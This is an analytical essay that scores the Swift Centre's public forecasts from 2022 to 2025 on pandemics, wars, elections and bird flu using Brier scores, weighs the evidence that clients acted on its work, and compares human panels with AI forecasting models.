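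The models have changed enormously since those forecasts, at least in cyber-security. In November 2026 the head of the NCSC warned that attackers could find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses "at a scale that was once unimaginable" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that used such flaws, so better hacking ability had not led directly to more harm. This is a reason to forecast hacking ability and harm separately, as the ransomware exercise did.

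### Did any client act differently?

The nuclear study is the strongest documented case because readers can compare its forecasts with the client's later recommendations. Hu and colleagues propose that retired military planners and civilian strategists review which American deployments China might mistake for preparations to attack. They also want both countries to promise not to move nuclear weapons into a conflict zone at the start of a crisis. Both proposals follow from the finding about deployment, so the forecasts seem to have influenced what the client emphasised.

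The workshops did not ask participants how to reduce the risk. Hu and colleagues took their policy ideas from the earlier exercise, in which forecasters had estimated how particular policies would change the chance of catastrophe. The new study does not estimate how much its own proposals would help, although a government would need that conditional forecast most.

The other evidence is weaker. Google DeepMind used the forecasts in a published paper, but the paper doesn't show that the company trained, tested or released a model differently as a result. Metrea's testimonial and Newport's account of advising a minister's team contain no example of a changed decision either.

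Confidentiality may explain some of this silence, but the centre could still collect better evidence by asking clients to write down their plans before and after seeing a forecast, and publishing only how many changed them.

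## How has its published work changed, and how accurate has it been?

The centre keeps most of its client work private, but since 2022 it has published forecasts on subjects in the news, which anyone can check against what happened. The first were magazine articles that mostly gave one estimate for each event. Later reports more often compare what would follow from different events, and readers can look up the forecasters' reasons in the charts.

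### Monkeypox and Ukraine, 2022

UnHerd, a British online magazine, ran three of the centre's articles in 2022, each adapted from a report on the centre's website. For the first, *Will you catch monkeypox?* (UnHerd, 2022), the forecasters gave 80% ranges like those in the later ransomware report. A good forecaster's 80% ranges contain the true value about 80% of the time and are as narrow as possible.

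The panel's central estimate was 45,000 monkeypox cases worldwide in 2022, with a range of 13,500 to 525,000. By 8 August countries had confirmed more than 30,000 cases, and the panel raised its central estimate to 392,500 in Swift Centre's *Monkeypox outlook*. Countries reported about 84,000 cases by the end of the year, and i-Base, a health information service, gives a later total of more than 91,000. The forecasts included undetected infections, so they can't be checked exactly, but the August estimate would be right only if nearly four in five cases went unreported.

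The British forecast is easier to judge because, according to the article, monitoring in Britain was likely to catch most cases. Health officials counted about 3,700 cases, so the panel's entire range of 6,000 to 85,000 was too high.

Six days later, *Will Putin use WMDs?* (UnHerd, 2022) gave the median estimates of fifteen forecasters on the war in Ukraine. These were a 12% chance of chemical or biological weapons being used before August 2023, a 21% chance of a full ceasefire before 2023, and an 8% chance that events involving Russian forces would kill 25 or more people on NATO territory before 2024.

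In October the panel turned to nuclear weapons. *Will Russia push the nuclear button?* (UnHerd, 2022) put the chance of a hostile nuclear detonation in Europe before 30 April 2023 at 9%, or about 1.3% for each 30 days. The forecasters estimated that if Ukraine retook Chaplynka, near Crimea, the risk over the next 30 days would rise to 5.5%, but that if it retook Mariupol, the risk would rise only to 1.6%. Most of them thought that if Russia used a nuclear weapon, it would do so before losing Mariupol.

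Three weeks later the panel cut its forecast from 9% to 4%. The shorter time left would have reduced it only to about 8%, so most of the fall came from the panel changing its view. Swift Centre attributed the change to Russia's commitment to conventional fighting, such as its strikes on Ukraine's power supply.

The same report covered 14 possible consequences of a detonation, and for many of them it also gave the chance without one. The forecasters put the chance of an American nuclear strike on Russia within 90 days at 11%, against almost zero otherwise. They put Putin's chance of leaving office at 44%, compared with 4.2% without a detonation. They thought a war over Taiwan by 2027 was slightly less likely after a detonation (21%) than without one (26%), partly because the shock might make China and the United States more careful. Individual estimates varied widely. The 58% chance that a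 NATO country would enter Ukraine combined answers from 1% to 90%. Nobody can score the forecasts that assumed a detonation, because no detonation happened.

### Linked questions, 2023

For Swift Centre's *Avian flu outbreak risks in 2023*, the panel estimated the chance of one confirmed case of bird flu passing between people before August, the chance of 100 cases, and the chance of 100 if there was one. These answers have to fit together:

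P(100 cases) = P(at least one case) × P(100 cases, given at least one)

Most forecasters put the chance of 100 cases at about 1%. To match that figure, the one forecaster who gave a 15% chance of a first case would need to give about a 7% chance of reaching 100 cases if a first one occurred. The centre reports that the panel's estimates were consistent. Asking for all three probabilities is an easy way to catch careless estimates, though consistent estimates can still be wrong.

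The centre does not seem to have published the Our World in Data series that the Future Fund's grant was partly for. The closest thing to it is Swift Centre's *Forecasting Britain's life expectancy*, a 2023 study of a long-run statistic. The panel expected life expectancy to reach 82.6 years in 2030, and then said how its answer would change under different conditions:

- If British productivity rose from about $59 to more than $65 an hour, life expectancy would be 1.8 years higher. The panel gave this less than a 25% chance.
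- If at least a fifth of adults took drugs such as semaglutide, which reduce appetite, it would be 1.2 years higher. The panel gave this a 38% chance.
- If the government raised public health grants from £3.5 billion to £5 billion, the forecasts would barely change.

A minister could use a list like this, but the centre read too much into it when it concluded that improving the economy would be the most effective way to lengthen lives. Some forecasters thought the most likely cause of such fast productivity growth was transformative AI, which would also improve healthcare directly. In that case, part of the 1.8 years would come from better medicine.

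The centre returned to current events in October 2023, within a week of Hamas's attack on Israel. In *Israel's war on Hamas is set to eclipse all previous Arab-Israeli conflicts*, its panel gave a 61% chance of more than 25,000 deaths in Gaza within six months. The 2014 war had killed about 2,400. The forecasters deliberately moved far from the base rate because Israel now wanted to remove Hamas from power, whereas earlier it had wanted only to stop its rockets. They were right to do so, as the toll passed 25,000 in January 2024.

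The Swift Centre's *How the Gaza war may escalate internationally* followed within days. It gave a 21% chance of a major Israeli attack on Iran and an 18% chance of a European riot as destructive as London's in 2011. By then the centre was linking its reports to interactive charts.

### Elections, AI and shorter deadlines, 2024 to 2026

The centre published forecasts for the 2024 British and American elections. *A Close Presidential Race*, published in October, gave Kamala Harris a 58% chance of winning. Most of the report compared what she and Donald Trump would do in office, which is more useful to a company or ministry than another estimate of who would win. Readers could move a cursor over the charts to see each forecaster's comments.

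In one of those comparisons, the panel gave a 35% chance that Trump, if elected, would revoke President Biden's executive order on AI safety in his first 100 days, against 1.2% for Harris. Trump revoked it on his first day in office. The forecasters had known that the Republican platform promised to revoke the order, but some had doubted that he would get to it within 100 days.

In early 2025 the panel returned to avian flu. The 2023 report had begun with a single case of human-to-human spread, but the main question in Swift Centre's *Bird Flu* was about 10,000 confirmed cases, which is much closer to what a health ministry fears. The average answer was 4.5%, but forecasters reached similar figures by adjusting in opposite directions. One started from a base rate of about 1% a year and went up because the virus was spreading among mammals. Another started from 4% for any flu pandemic and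 went down because bird flu had never spread steadily between people. The first also said that untraceable cases in random hospital screenings would raise the estimate sharply, and clients can still watch for such cases long after the 4.5% is out of date.

The ransomware report followed in April. In May the centre published *Will India and Pakistan go to war?* (UnHerd, 2025), its first UnHerd article in two and a half years. Gunmen had killed 26 civilians in Kashmir, and the centre asked its panel for rapid forecasts of what would follow. The main forecast covered only the period up to 15 May. UnHerd's author page for the centre, *Swift Centre Forecasters*, lists only these four articles.

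According to Longterm Wiki's *Swift Centre* (2026), an online reference entry with a machine-written summary, the centre now also runs its own "Strategic Insights" page for public forecasts and a subscription service called "Ahead of the Curve". The entry lists the *Financial Times* and the political website CapX as clients. Its example of a current question is whether Chevron would stop producing or exporting oil in Venezuela before 2027 if the United States took military action there. The 2026 nuclear study with PAX sapiens also uses conditions like this, at much greater length.

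### Scoring the July 2022 forecasts

The three Ukraine forecasts from July 2022 are easy to check. There was no ceasefire that year. A stray missile killed two people in Poland in November 2022, much as the forecasters had imagined, but this fell short of the forecast's threshold of 25 deaths.

The forecast on chemical weapons is harder to judge. Ukraine accused Russia of dropping tear gas grenades on Ukrainian troops during the forecast period. In May 2024 the US State Department concluded that Russia had used tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent, in the war, but it did not say when this began. International law forbids using tear gas as a weapon of war but allows police to use it. The answer depends on which substances count and whose evidence the judge accepts. One forecaster had warned that a "yes" ruling was less likely than the use of such weapons.

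| Forecast | Probability | Brier score if chemical weapons were not used | Brier score if they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire | 21% | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| 25 deaths on NATO territory | 8% | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Chemical or biological weapons | 12% | 0.014 | 0.774 |
| Average | | 0.02 | 0.27 |

An average of 0.02 is nearly perfect, while 0.27 is worse than answering 50% every time. Both columns use the same forecasts, and the averages differ only because of one disputed ruling.

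### Other forecasts with known outcomes

The next table applies the same test to some later forecasts. The conditional ones are included only where the condition was met.

| Published | Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Nuclear detonation in Europe before 30 April 2023 | 9% | No | 0.008 |
| October 2022 | Ukraine retakes Sievierodonetsk before April 2023 | 71% | No | 0.504 |
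| 2023 | Labour prime minister after the next election | 85% | Yes | 0.023 |
| October 2023 | More than 25,000 deaths in Gaza within six months | 61% | Yes | 0.152 |
| October 2024 | Harris wins | 58% | No | 0.336 |
| October 2024 | Trump, if elected, revokes the AI order within 100 days | 35% | Yes | 0.423 |
| Early 2025 | 10,000 human-to-human bird flu cases in 2025 | 4.5% | No | 0.002 |
| May 2025 | 100 uniformed casualties between India and Pakistan by 15 May | 8.5% | No | 0.007 |
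| May 2025 | Indus treaty restored by the end of 2025, if casualties stay under 100 | 67% | No | 0.449 |

The panel did very well when it was confident, but four of its five forecasts with probabilities between 35% and 71% fell on the wrong side of 50%. If the events were unrelated, a well-calibrated panel would do that badly about 6% of the time. This could be bad luck, especially as the table leaves out many forecasts, but it is a reason to want the full list.

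Good scores on rare events are also weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem. One member of the panel put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack at 0.05% when the group said 4%. The group's figure was 80 times higher, and a government would prepare very differently for the two risks. But because no attack came, the forecaster's score was better than the group's by less than 0.002. Only a very large number of such questions could show whose estimate was more accurate.

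The October 2022 panel also gave Ukraine a 48% chance of retaking Melitopol, 44% for Chaplynka and 21% for Mariupol. Ukraine retook none of them. With Sievierodonetsk included, the four forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.24, about as bad as always forecasting 50%. But all four reflect the same mistake about how far Ukraine would advance, so they are weaker evidence of the panel's accuracy than four unrelated forecasts would be.

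The India and Pakistan forecast scored well even though serious fighting broke out two days after the article appeared. Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025) reports that around 70 soldiers and civilians died over four days, as the two countries fired missiles deep into each other's territory for the first time since both acquired nuclear weapons. The panel was right that the fighting would stay below its threshold, but a company with staff in Lahore would probably have set a lower threshold.

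Even that threshold was unclear. In military usage "casualties" includes the wounded, and Pakistan alone reported 11 dead and 78 wounded among its forces. The forecasters discussed the question as if it meant deaths, which makes "no" the sensible answer. If the wounded are counted, the total would be close to or above 100, and a "yes" resolution would have given a score of 0.84.

One forecast in the same article was clearly wrong. India had suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the rivers the two countries share, and the panel thought India would probably restore it by the end of the year if the fighting stayed limited. The treaty was still suspended when the year ended. Dawn's *Next India-Pakistan conflict may be 'more dangerous', analysts warn* describes water as a possible cause of another conflict, since about 80% of Pakistan's farming depends on the Indus basin.

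### The centre's review of 2025

In *2025 – A Year in Review*, the centre scored its own accuracy and reported an average Brier score of 0.115 on 13 public forecasts that resolved that year, according to Longterm Wiki. The successes it listed included forecasts that India and Pakistan would not fight a major war, that there would be no bird flu pandemic, and that oil markets would hold up despite the conflict between Israel and Iran. It also said it had identified the risk of a clash between the United States and Venezuela before the mainstream media.

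The Swift Centre admitted that it got a forecast about liquefied natural gas wrong. According to the wiki, the panel underestimated the growth in prices because it did not foresee a fall in Chinese imports. That is odd, because lower demand from such a large buyer should push prices down. The wiki also says the panel assumed trend growth of 3.7% after 2.8% in 2024, which sounds more like growth in the volume of gas used or traded. The panel probably overestimated growth in volume, and the wiki's account of the error is garbled. The wiki's biography of Newport also says he worked for Transport Canada, which does not match his own account of his career, so its other details need some caution too.

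Even if 0.115 is exactly right, it is hard to interpret without the 13 questions. Someone who answered 10% to every question would have scored 0.07 if one of the events happened, 0.13 if two did and 0.26 if four did. The panel's 0.115 would be poor in the first case and excellent in the last. The wiki calls the score evidence of strong calibration on unlikely, high-impact events, but 0.115 would be unremarkable if nearly all the events were unlikely and failed to happen.

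The list would also show whether the Indus forecast counted. If it did, that one miss accounts for about 30% of the total error.

Comparing scores from different sets of questions is also unreliable. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* lists one blogger's Brier scores from several forecasting contests, which range from 0.12 to 0.28. A score of 0.23 put the blogger 17th out of 378 in one contest, while a better score of 0.21 put them only 138th out of 2,087 in another, because the questions in the first were harder. The centre could solve this by publishing another forecast next to its own, such as a market price from the same day or a simple base rate.

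Thirteen questions is also a very small sample. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that in a 50-question tournament, a forecaster whose answers contain considerable random error would beat a perfect one 24% of the time. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) needed 1,417 questions to detect differences of 0.004. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so with 13 similar questions the smallest detectable difference would be about ten times larger, or 0.04. Thirteen questions therefore could not reliably distinguish the centre's 0.115 from a rival's 0.15.

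The centre's public forecasts may not represent the rest of its work. It chooses which subjects to forecast publicly, and outsiders cannot check the confidential forecasts that clients pay for. It could publish an average accuracy score for these without naming clients, but readers would have to trust its own judgement of what happened.

### People and AI systems

Two kinds of competitor to the centre's panel have become stronger. One is the subject expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022 about risks such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. At least on these subjects, which are close to the centre's own, this counts against Story's view that a good forecasting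 record generally beats expertise.

The other competitor is AI. In 2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* found that the best models were more accurate than the general crowd on Metaculus but clearly less accurate than a group of expert forecasters. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing comparison, and the best model scored 0.101 (lower scores are better). The institute projected from the trend that AI would match superforecasters around the end of 2026. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these results don't show that people are still ahead.

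AI systems can also be tested on a larger scale than any human panel. Liptay and colleagues gave AI agents questions about past events and let them search only a fixed collection of 15 million documents, so that they could not look up the answers. The agents wrote out their reasoning for every question, so written explanations no longer distinguish human panels from AI systems.

The centre could measure what its panel adds over a leading AI model with little effort. It could put each public question to the model on the day it publishes its own forecast, then score both forecasts once the outcome is known.
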